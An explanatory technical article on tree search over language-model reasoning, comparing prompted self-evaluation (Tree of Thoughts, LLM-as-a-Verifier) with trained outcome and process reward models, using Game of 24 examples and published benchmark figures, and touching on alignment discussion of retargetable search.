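# Where the objective lies in language-model search: prompted self-evaluation versus trained process reward models

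## What is the objective of a search over a language model's reasoning?

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. When it solves a maths problem without search, it writes its reasoning from start to finish, and a bad first step can make everything that follows wrong. One remedy is search, in which the model writes several possible next steps, something scores them, and a fixed procedure keeps the promising ones and drops the rest. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as search through a tree of partial solutions in the 1950s, and *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models. By the time *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field, such methods had become a large part of "test-time scaling", which means spending more computation when a model answers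 a question, without changing its weights.

The objective of a search over a language model's reasoning depends largely on the scores it uses. Engineers can get these scores by telling a language model in ordinary words what to look for and having it rate each step, or by collecting solutions labeled right or wrong and training a model until its scores match the labels. The objective is much easier to locate in the first method, where it is written in a sentence that anyone can read and edit.

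### Proposer, evaluator, search rule

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) divides these systems into a generator, a discriminator and a planning method. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms proposer and verifier. Papers use different terms for nearly the same division. The *proposer* is the language model that writes candidate steps or whole solutions. The *evaluator* is whatever scores each candidate. The *search rule* is the procedure that uses the scores to choose which candidates to keep, extend or return.

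In *prompted self-evaluation*, a language model evaluates reasoning by following written instructions, and it is usually the same model that proposed the reasoning. A *trained verifier* is a model whose weights are fitted to labels. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a trained verifier that scores complete solutions, while a *process reward model* (PRM) is one that scores each step of an unfinished solution. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes a PRM's score as an estimate of how likely the reasoning so far is to end in a correct answer.

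For the search rule the two kinds are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues put the same question to all their evaluators, whether a given program was correct, and took the probability of the next word being "Yes" as the score. Some of the evaluators were off-the-shelf models with a prompt. Others were copies of the model CodeLlama that the group had trained to answer that very question. Either way a number between 0 and 1 came out, and the rest of the system ran on it. Yao and colleagues count this modularity among the attractions of their framework, since a designer can vary the generation, the evaluation and the search procedure independently. (The separation is less clean than it sounds when one model both proposes and evaluates. The two parts then share every weight and differ only in their prompts.)

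### What the search rule does with the scores

The simplest rule is *best-of-N*. The proposer writes N complete solutions, the evaluator scores each one, and the system returns the highest scorer. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) this takes one line:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} V(x, y_i)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, the $y_i$ are the candidate solutions and $V$ is the evaluator. Snell and colleagues used a weighted variant, which sums the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. An answer that appears five times with middling scores can then beat one that appears once with a high score.

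*Beam search* uses the evaluator earlier. In Snell and colleagues' version, the proposer samples N first steps, a PRM scores them, and the best N/M are kept. The proposer then writes M continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end or 40 rounds have passed. With N = 16 and M = 4, each round keeps four candidates and gives each four continuations. This avoids the computation of finishing bad solutions, but the search cannot return to a step it has discarded. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study beam search that ranks unfinished text by the model's own estimated probabilities. They prove that unless the correct path outranks its rivals at every depth, there are cases where a beam of width one loses that path at least three times in four, however many samples the system draws.

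*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) is more forgiving. Rémi Coulom introduced it for computer Go in 2006, and the single-player form that Wei and colleagues describe runs through four phases again and again. It selects a path through the existing tree, expands the end of that path with new steps from the proposer, simulates the rest of the solution to get a value, and passes that value back up the path. To select, it takes at each state $s$ the step $a$ with the highest

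$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the step, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the step there. The second term is large for steps that have rarely been tried, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. The search can therefore return to a branch that scored poorly early on, whereas beam search never returns to a branch it has dropped.

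### Goal test and heuristic

The classical theory of search separates two jobs that an evaluator in these systems often does at once. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *State Spaces* defines a search problem as consisting of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the result of each action, a goal, and a standard for how good a solution has to be. The goal is expressed as a function, the *goal test*, that is true of a state that satisfies the goal and false otherwise. In a search over reasoning, the goal test determines whether a finished candidate counts as a solution.

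A search that has only a goal test can recognise a solution when it reaches one, but until then it can only go through the options in some fixed order. To do better it needs a *heuristic*, an estimate of how promising an unfinished candidate is. In the same textbook's section *Informed (Heuristic) Search*, the heuristic estimates the cost of the cheapest path to the goal, so low numbers are good. Evaluators for language models usually do the opposite and give promising steps high scores. The estimate can be badly wrong. On one of the textbook's example maps for a delivery robot, no location except the goal has a lower estimated cost than location E, yet no path leads from E to the goal.

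Yao and colleagues classify their evaluator as a heuristic. Earlier heuristics were either programmed by hand, as in the chess machine Deep Blue, or learned, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Yao and colleagues propose a third option: having a language model reason about the state.

In practice, this distinction is often unclear because many reasoning problems come without a usable goal test. A system working on a new maths problem, for example, does not have the answer to check against. In He and colleagues' formal setup, each finished response has a true reward, but the designer typically cannot access it and uses an approximate reward model instead. The evaluator's score for a finished solution then serves as the goal test. He and colleagues also remark that the step-by-step scores in beam search often fail to match any single objective that holds across the whole solution.

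### One puzzle, two targets

The Game of 24 is small enough to check all of this by hand. The player must combine four given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each number exactly once, to make 24. Yao and colleagues used the game to test Tree of Thoughts, and it is still used as a testbed. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) treats it as a search in which a state is the list of operations so far and the remaining numbers. One line of code can test for the goal by checking that the expression is complete, uses each input once, and equals 24.

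In an example from Yao and colleagues, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. Suppose the first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Now suppose someone changes the target to 26.

| Next step | Numbers left | Target 24 | Target 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | wins (4 × 6) | loses |
| 4 × 4 = 16 | 10, 16 | loses | wins (10 + 16) |
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | loses | loses |

A single operation on two of the numbers 4, 4 and 10 can give ten different results. Only 6 can lead to 24, and only 16 can lead to 26. If the target changes from 24 to 26, an evaluator that rated steps well for 24 must therefore reverse its ratings of the steps to 6 and 16 and keep its ratings of the other eight, which lead to neither target.

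The rest of the system barely changes. The proposer can still list legal steps, the search rule can still keep whatever scores highest, and the goal test needs only one new number. But with a narrow beam, changing the goal test alone would be useless. The evaluator would still score 10 − 4 = 6 above 4 × 4 = 16, so the search rule would discard 4 × 4 = 16, and the new test would reject every finished candidate that reached it.

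To change the target from 24 to 26 for an evaluator whose prompt contains the number, someone can edit the prompt, though whether the ratings then reverse has to be tested by experiment. A trained verifier that sees only the numbers and the steps so far receives the same input under both targets, so it gives the same scores unless someone changes its weights. The alternative is to include the target in the input from the start, as a related puzzle, Countdown, already does. Countdown's targets vary, as *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) notes in comparing the two games. In the version that *LLM-First Search* (2025) uses as a benchmark, the target is drawn at random between 10 and 100 and appears first in the description of every state.

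### Retargeting

*Retargeting* a search means changing its goal while leaving the rest of it alone. The term comes from a discussion among AI alignment researchers about what kind of search might arise inside trained systems. John Wentworth's essay *What's General-Purpose Search* gives the clearest statement of the idea. It defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Wentworth deliberately defines search by its inputs and outputs because he thinks too many people equate it with "babble and prune", which means generating candidates and discarding the bad ones. In his example, people planning a trip to the shops mostly reason about constraints and subproblems instead. Searches like Tree of Thoughts are much closer to babble and prune than to this kind of planning,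 although they prune partial plans as well as whole ones. They can still meet Wentworth's definition if they accept a wide enough range of goals.

Wentworth treats retargetability as the key property because searches can involve subproblems with different targets. A route-finder looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle benefits from first looking for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and it can use the same procedure for both if that procedure accepts any pair of endpoints. Similarly, in the number puzzle, one way to get 24 from 4, 4 and 10 is to set aside a 4 and make 6 from the remaining 4 and 10. A solver built only for 24 can't solve this smaller puzzle. Wentworth expects training to favour retargetable search because one procedure that works on every subproblem takes less space to encode than many special-purpose ones.

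Heuristics make search efficient, and Wentworth argues that they depend mostly on the environment and only a little on the goal. Straight-line distance, for instance, is a decent guide for almost any road trip. A new goal may therefore not require new heuristics, even though heuristics tend to be specialised.

The puzzle partly supports him. Eight of the ten ratings still hold when the target changes, as does a rule of thumb like the one Yao and colleagues mention, that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. But the two ratings that decide the game no longer hold. Straight-line distance also depends on the goal more than it appears to, since it takes the destination as an input and every number it produces changes when the destination does. Whether anyone could retarget a trained system in this way is disputed. In a reply to Wentworth's companion post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*,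 Rohin Shah objected that for a classical heuristic search one would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal.

One question about searches over a language model's reasoning is where the objective lies in each design. With a prompted evaluator, the natural answer is the sentence in the prompt that contains "24", but the model's interpretation of that sentence and any goal test at the end also matter. With a trained verifier, possible answers include the weights, the labels used to train them, and the instructions the labellers followed. Choosing among these requires a test for whether an objective is in one place rather than another.

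The other question is whether retraining a verifier is a weaker kind of retargeting than rewriting a prompt. Wentworth calls a search retargetable if it accepts a new goal as an input, and editing a prompt fits that definition almost exactly. Retraining instead replaces the evaluator and leaves the proposer and search rule unchanged. If both methods reverse the two ratings and leave the other eight intact, it is not clear that they differ in anything except the effort they require.

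## How does search work when a prompted model scores the steps?

In Tree of Thoughts, the same language model proposes and scores the steps, without being trained for either task. To apply the method to a new kind of problem, a designer has to choose how long a step is, how the model proposes and rates steps, and which search algorithm uses the ratings.

Yao and colleagues call a step a "thought". In the Game of 24, a thought is one line of arithmetic; in a crossword, it is one word; and in a short piece of writing, it is a plan for the whole piece. A thought has to be short enough that the model can produce several good, varied ones, but long enough to judge. A single syllable contains almost nothing to evaluate.

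The model can propose thoughts in two ways. When many different thoughts are possible, as with plans for an essay, the program runs the same prompt several times and relies on chance to make the results differ. In the Game of 24, repeated runs would soon produce the same lines of arithmetic, so the program prompts the model once for a list of different next steps.

### Where the number 24 occurs

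Yao (2023), in *tree of thought llm*, published the program with all its prompts, so anyone can check which words state the goal. The prompt for proposing steps doesn't mention the target number, 24. It shows the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14, lists eight legal steps with the numbers left after each, and then gives the model the current numbers to treat the same way.

The rating prompt contains the target. It begins "Evaluate if given numbers can reach 24" and offers the ratings "sure", "likely" and "impossible". (The paper has "maybe" where the code has "likely".) Eight worked examples follow. In the example for 10 and 14, the sum is 24 and the rating is "sure". For 1, 3 and 3, two combinations fail and the numbers are all too small, so the rating is "impossible". For 5, 7 and 8, two combinations also fail, but the numbers are in a reasonable range, so the rating is "likely". The examples also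 show the model how to rate, by trying a few combinations and, if none works, judging by the size of the numbers.

One of them is a poor example to follow because, after two failed attempts, it rates 5, 6 and 6 as only "likely" to reach 24, although 5 × 6 − 6 = 24.

The examples specify the goal, as the opening line does. If someone changes 24 to 26 only in the opening line, two of the "sure" examples become false, because neither 10 and 14 nor 4, 9 and 11 can make 26. A third example, 4, 4 and 10, is still correctly labeled "sure" because 4 × 4 + 10 = 26, but the calculation printed under it is (10 − 4) × 4 = 24.

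### One round of the search

The program gets three ratings for each candidate, turns each rating into a number, and adds them up. "Sure" counts as 20, "likely" as 1 and "impossible" as 0.001. These values are ad hoc, according to a comment in the code. The program uses breadth-first search with pruning. It extends all surviving candidates by one step, scores the results together and keeps the best five.

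Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 again. The table shows six of the possible first steps, with ratings invented for illustration.

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Three ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes | sure, sure, sure | 60 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes | sure, likely, likely | 22 |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | no | sure, impossible, impossible | 20.002 |
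| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | yes | likely, likely, likely | 3 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | no | likely, impossible, impossible | 1.002 |

If these were all the candidates, the program would drop 4 × 9 = 36 and extend the other five. The model can copy its verdict on the top candidate from the prompt, where 4, 4 and 10 is a worked example. In the third row, one mistaken "sure" outweighs two ratings of "impossible" and lifts a dead end above 13 − 10 = 3, which does lead to a solution. If the ratings were converted to 3, 2 and 1 instead, the order of those two rows would reverse. The search's preferences therefore depend partly on three constants that a programmer picked, in addition to the prompt and the model's weights.

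Two more rounds leave each candidate with a single number. If that number is 24, the program switches to another prompt, which also contains 24, and the model writes out the complete expression. The program then uses a last prompt to have the model judge whether the expression uses each input once and reaches 24. Because the model also performs this goal test, Yao warns that the final output can be wrong. The code includes an exact arithmetic check, but uses it for grading results. Changing the published program's target would mean editing the rating prompt and its examples, the two prompts for the final answer, and two lines of code that contain 24.

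### The 2023 result

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on 100 fairly hard games. The model solved 4% with *chain-of-thought* prompting, where it writes out its reasoning once from start to finish. With Tree of Thoughts, it solved 74%, or 45% when the search kept only one candidate per step.

The gap between 4% and 74% somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because it compares one attempt with a procedure that uses far more computation. If a game counts as solved whenever any of 100 chain-of-thought attempts succeeds, the success rate is 49%, at a cost of 47 cents per game against 74 cents for the search. The search still leads by 25 points, even though the 49% figure assumes a perfect selector. An error analysis suggests that the lead comes from catching early mistakes, since about 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already gone wrong in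 their first step, and an evaluator that rates first steps can catch such errors. In a later rerun, Yao got 69% and attributed the difference to randomness in the model's output, so gaps of about five points between versions of the system mean little.

### Voting when there is nothing to calculate

For some tasks, candidates are hard to rate one at a time. In a second task, the model received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. Yao and colleagues replaced the rating prompt with a vote. The model wrote five plans, then compared them five times, voting each time for the most promising. It wrote five passages from the plan with the most votes and chose among them in the same way. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, people preferred the resulting passage to a chain-of-thought passage in 41 pairs, preferred the chain-of-thought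 passage in 21, and found the two about equal in 38.

The voting prompt contains hardly any description of the goal. It refers to an instruction and several choices and has the model decide which choice is "most promising". In the published code, the function that assembles this prompt adds the choices but leaves out the instruction. The model has to infer the task from the plans, and its criteria for a promising plan come almost entirely from its weights. The same paper's rating prompt for the Game of 24, where a reader can find the target in the text, is close to the opposite extreme.

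### Token probabilities, self-ratings and feedback from outside

Ratings and votes are not the only scores that a prompted model can provide. Three other systems from 2023 obtained theirs differently.

RAP (Reasoning via Planning) uses Monte Carlo tree search. Wei and colleagues describe the language model as a world model that predicts both the next state and the reward. Some of that reward comes from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, the short pieces of text it produces one at a time. A step to which the model assigns a high probability can therefore earn a higher reward.

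Self-evaluation guided beam search combines the probability of a step with the model's own rating of how likely the step is to be correct. It represents steps as program code, which Yao and colleagues consider a poor fit for tasks like creative writing. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is for models that act in an environment, for instance by running code or using a website. It adds feedback from the environment to the model's own ratings, so a failed test can lower a score the model would have set too high.

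### The score as an average over grades

A rating in words loses information because the model prints only one grade, even when it gives two grades similar probabilities. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, keep this information by reading the probabilities of all the grades. Despite the name, their evaluator is prompted, not trained for the task. They use it mostly on *trajectories*, complete records of what an AI agent did on a task.

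Their prompt casts the model as an expert reviewer and contains the criterion, the task and two trajectories. The model analyses both and grades each from 1 to 20, where 1 means incorrect, 10 borderline and 20 correct. The scale the model actually sees uses letters, which makes the probabilities easier to read off. The score of a trajectory $\tau$ on a task $x$ is

$$R(x,\tau)=\frac{\sum_{c,k}E_{c,k}}{CK},\qquad\text{where}\quad E_{c,k}=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\phi(v_g)\,p_\theta(v_g\mid x,c,\tau)$$

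Here $G$ is the number of grades, $v_g$ is the token for grade $g$, and $\phi(v_g)$ is the grade's numerical value. The model with weights $\theta$ assigns that token probability $p_\theta(v_g\mid x,c,\tau)$ under criterion $c$. The term $E_{c,k}$ is the expected grade from one evaluation under criterion $c$, and $R$ averages these expected grades over $K$ repeated evaluations and $C$ criteria.

A scale of five grades is enough to see the effect. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to two trajectories, A and B:

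| | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Likeliest grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.3 |

An ordinary judge prints a 5 for both, so they tie, but A has the higher expected grade. If a second criterion gives A an expected grade of 4.0 and B 4.4, the averages become 4.25 and 4.35, and B wins. This result depends on weighting the criteria equally, which is set in the formula, not the prompt.

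To choose among many trajectories, Kwok and colleagues rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and convert each pair into a probability that one is better:

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,\tau_i)-R(x,\tau_j))}}$$

For B against A this gives 0.506, barely above an even chance. The search selects the trajectory with the highest average over its comparisons. Comparing every pair takes much more computation as the number of trajectories grows, so the search first compares each trajectory with its neighbors in a ring, picks a few leaders, and then compares the rest only with those leaders. With 20 attempts per task, this reached 67.1% using nine leaders, against 67.4% for comparing all pairs and 52.6% for a single attempt.

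### What finer scales, repetition and separate criteria add

Kwok and colleagues measured each ingredient on Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out on the command line. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the evaluator. Accuracy is how often it scored a successful trajectory above a failed one for the same task.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
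| From 1 grade to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
| From any one criterion to three combined | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

"1 grade" presumably means reading only the most likely grade, since a scale with a single grade would give everything the same score. The gains are modest and come from one evaluator and 200 trajectories.

Most of the benefit of a finer scale comes from breaking ties. With one evaluation each, the ordinary judge produced ties in 26.7% of comparisons, while the expected grade produced none. A single pass with the expected grade was about as accurate as the average of 16 passes with the ordinary judge.

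However, breaking a tie can favor the wrong trajectory. In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One trajectory tested the new query properly, while the other compared it against an altered copy of the database and failed. Over 100 evaluations on a five-grade scale, the ordinary judge preferred the right trajectory 12 times, tied 88 times and never preferred the wrong one. Using expected grades on the same scale favored the right trajectory 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With 20 grades, the split was 77 to 23. Tossing a coin for each of the judge's 88 ties would have given about 56 right choices, which is a fairer baseline than 12. The evaluator's written analyses did identify the flaw, but in mild words that made it seem minor.

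Repeating an evaluation averages out random errors, because the model writes a new analysis each time. It can't remove an error that the model makes every time, and the gains shrink as repetitions increase. Splitting the criterion addresses a different problem, which is that a model asked whether a trajectory is "correct" may focus on whichever aspect stands out in the prompt. Kwok and colleagues had the model judge separately whether the work met all requirements, whether the output had the right form, and whether the logs were free of errors.

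Better scoring improves the final choice only modestly. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, the average attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and the attempt the evaluator picked succeeded 86.5% of the time. A perfect evaluator would have reached 92.1%, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

Those figures are for finished work. Kwok and colleagues also had the evaluator choose among candidate actions at each step, which is closer to Tree of Thoughts. Going from one candidate per step to nine raised success from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, and from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a benchmark of agents that use tools. One weakness of the score as a heuristic for unfinished work is that it tends to rise as a trajectory gets longer, even in failed runs. The rank correlation between a step's position and its score was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77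 in failed ones. The score may rise much less in failed runs, since a rank correlation doesn't measure how steep the rise is, but a rising score alone does not show that an agent is on the right track.

### What the prompt supplies and what the weights supply

The prompt supplies the criterion, the scale with its fixed points, and any examples. The ability to apply them comes from the model's weights. Yao and colleagues separated the two contributions fairly well by keeping the Game of 24 search the same and switching the model in each role between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5.

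| Proposer | Evaluator | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Using a weaker evaluator lowered performance by 10 points, even though the stated goal was unchanged. Using a weaker proposer lowered it far more, which suggests that finding good steps was the harder part of this game.

The crossword experiments show the same dependence. The search abandoned a branch as soon as the model rated any remaining clue impossible to fill. GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda", so it could reject a correct grid. When Yao and colleagues switched this pruning off, the search found the solutions to four of the 20 puzzles, three of which it had missed with pruning on, but the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%. Rewording the prompt would hardly have helped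 with "agend", since the instruction was already clear and the model didn't know the word.

A model's weights can also add preferences that nobody wrote down. For example, a model may favour whichever trajectory comes first in the prompt, so the ring in Kwok and colleagues' method puts each trajectory first once and second once.

Two models can also share the work of evaluation. GPT-5.5's token probabilities are not available to users, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the work from it. With one evaluation each, the pair was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own printed grades. Evidently, GPT-5.5's printed grades left out some of the information in its analyses that helps tell good work from bad.

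Kwok and colleagues call their method training-free because it requires no training of its own, but the models it runs on have been trained. Wei and colleagues distinguish rewards in search, which guide work on one problem without changing a model's weights, from rewards in reinforcement learning, which make lasting changes to the weights. A prompted evaluator scores steps using weights that earlier rewards have shaped. Developers now often have a model attempt problems with known answers and reward the attempts that reach the right answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized this practice with its R1 model in 2025.

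Kwok and colleagues did this on a small scale with Qwen3-8B, an open model, and competition math problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem and earned a reward for correct results and correct formatting. Early in training, all 16 answers are often wrong, so comparing them teaches the model nothing. The group therefore added a small reward for the quality of the reasoning, scored by a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the model reached a given accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps.

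If this Qwen model were later used as an evaluator, its training would already bias it towards answers that hold up when checked. That bias would probably help when the criterion is correctness, but could interfere when the criterion is something else. The experiment also moved a written criterion from Gemini's grading prompt into Qwen's weights, so the criterion still affects Qwen's reasoning after training, even when Qwen isn't shown the prompt.

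## How does search work when a trained verifier scores the steps?

A designer who trains a verifier can use labeled solutions instead of describing good reasoning in words. The search runs as before, with the verifier's scores replacing ratings like "sure" and "impossible", but the steps it favors now depend on how the solutions were labeled. Several labeling rules sound similar but train a verifier to measure different things.

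### Labels for final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern for outcome reward models. They introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and briefly trained a GPT-3 model to write solutions to them. This generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labeled each solution correct or incorrect by checking only the final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. At test time, the system used best-of-N with 100 solutions per problem.

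Fitting a verifier means lowering its *cross-entropy loss*. For a solution with label $y$ (1 if correct, 0 if not) and a score $r$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$L = -\left[\,y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The loss also determines what the score estimates. Suppose many solutions begin the same way and a fraction $q$ of them end in the right answer. The slope of their average loss with respect to the score $r$ is $-q/r + (1-q)/(1-r)$, which is zero when $r = q$, so the best possible score is $q$. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier scores the solution after every token, and the target each time is the label of the whole solution. The ideal score partway through is therefore the fraction of the generator's solutions with that beginning that reach the right answer. In reinforcement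 learning, such an estimate of future success is called a *value function*. An ORM trained this way can score unfinished solutions without being trained on step labels.

### Labels for steps

A model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning, so Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people label individual steps. The annotators saw a GSM8K problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the correct solution could not be reached without undoing it. All steps before the mistake received the label "correct", and the mistake and all later steps received the label "incorrect". This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

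Their ORM's scores unexpectedly agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. A plausible reason is that wrong reasoning about a simple word problem seldom ends in the right number. The two kinds of label therefore mostly coincide, and training on final-answer labels does not determine which kind the verifier learns to predict.

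Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels, on the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. Their PRM800K contains about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions, and researchers still use it: *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on a fifth of it. The labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and chose among three labels:

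| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Positive | The step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it makes progress towards the solution |
| Neutral | The step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress |
| Negative | Anything else |

Most of the solutions the labelers saw were wrong. Lightman and colleagues chose wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, because each one had to contain a mistake that the PRM had missed.

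The loss for a PRM is the sum of the losses for individual steps. Labelers usually stopped at the first mistake, so the sum ends with that step, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this as the standard formula. If a verifier scores three steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the third is the first wrong one, the loss is $-[\log 0.9 + \log 0.8 + \log(1-0.3)] = 0.69$. The loss excludes later steps because it is unclear what "correct" would mean after a mistake. The model reads the question and the steps as one text. In *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for such systems, a marker follows each step, and the model predicts "+" or "−" at the marker.

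To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues trained small verifiers on the same solutions, with either step or outcome labels from their large PRM. The verifiers trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often at every training set size. Step labels show where the mistake in a wrong solution is, whereas a verifier trained on outcome labels has to infer it.

### One score from many

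Best-of-N needs one number per solution, so a designer who uses a PRM must combine its step scores. The usual choices are the last score, the lowest score and the product of all of them. With these invented scores, each rule picks a different winner:

| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.66 |
| B | 0.95, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.76** |
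| C | 0.6, 0.7, 0.99 | **0.99** | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores. If each score is the probability that its step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that every step is correct. They note that the product slightly favors short solutions, as it does here. They also counted neutral steps as positive, so a true but useless step could get the highest score. Neither choice changed accuracy much. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%.

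### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labelers with a program. To label a step, a language model called the completer continues the solution from that step $N$ times, and the program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it estimates a quantity by random sampling. It yields two kinds of label:

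$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*],\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if at least one } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

Suppose a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 20, and the question is how many rolls are left. A solution begins "3 × 12 = 38". The completer continues from there eight times. Five continuations use 38 and answer 18, while three recalculate the product and correctly answer 16. The soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1, although a human labeler would have marked the step as wrong.

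A correct step in a hard problem can also be wrongly labeled 0 under both rules, if the completer never reaches the correct answer from it. In both cases, the label depends on the completer as well as the step. A better completer that recovered from "38" seven times out of eight would raise the soft label to 0.875, even though the step is the same.

The hard label also depends on the number of attempts. If the completer succeeds from a given step with probability $p$, the chance of a hard label of 1 is $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.05$, this is 19% with four attempts, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. When Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand, they found that the hard labels were 86% accurate with four attempts and less accurate with more, which they attribute to false positives. Soft labels improve with more attempts but are imprecise when there are few. With eight attempts and a true success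 rate of 0.375, the standard error is about 0.17.

Wang and colleagues explicitly define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. This is a reasonable goal for a search, but it is closer to what Cobbe and colleagues' ORM estimates partway through a solution than to what PRM800K's labelers judged.

### What happens when only the labels change

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares verifiers trained on labels from people, Monte Carlo sampling and a prompted language model. In the best-of-8 test, the verifier chose one of eight solutions, and the choice was scored only on its final answer. In ProcessBench, the verifier had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The F1 score combines its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones.

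| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Prompted model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The three verifiers rank in opposite order on the two tests. Their best-of-8 scores differ little, and all three fall below a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The gaps are large for finding errors. The first row differs from the others in more than its labels, because PRM800K labels a different set of solutions, written by a version of GPT-4. The last two rows use the same solutions, and the prompted model's labels beat the Monte Carlo labels by more than six points at finding errors.

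Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. A PRM is meant to mark these solutions down, but doing so can lower its best-of-8 score. On ProcessBench cases of this kind, a verifier trained on PRM800K found the error 38.2% of the time, while the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels found it 3.8% of the time. Monte Carlo labeling makes such misses almost inevitable, because it counts a flawed step as good whenever the completer can still reach the right answer from it.

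This also explains an earlier result that seems to show the opposite. Wang and colleagues found that their automatic labels beat PRM800K on MATH, but they measured how often the chosen solution had the right answer, which is close to what their labels measure. They also had four times as much data, from solutions more like those in their test.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on the labels. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better with the other two kinds of labels. If each score estimates the chance of eventual success, multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly.

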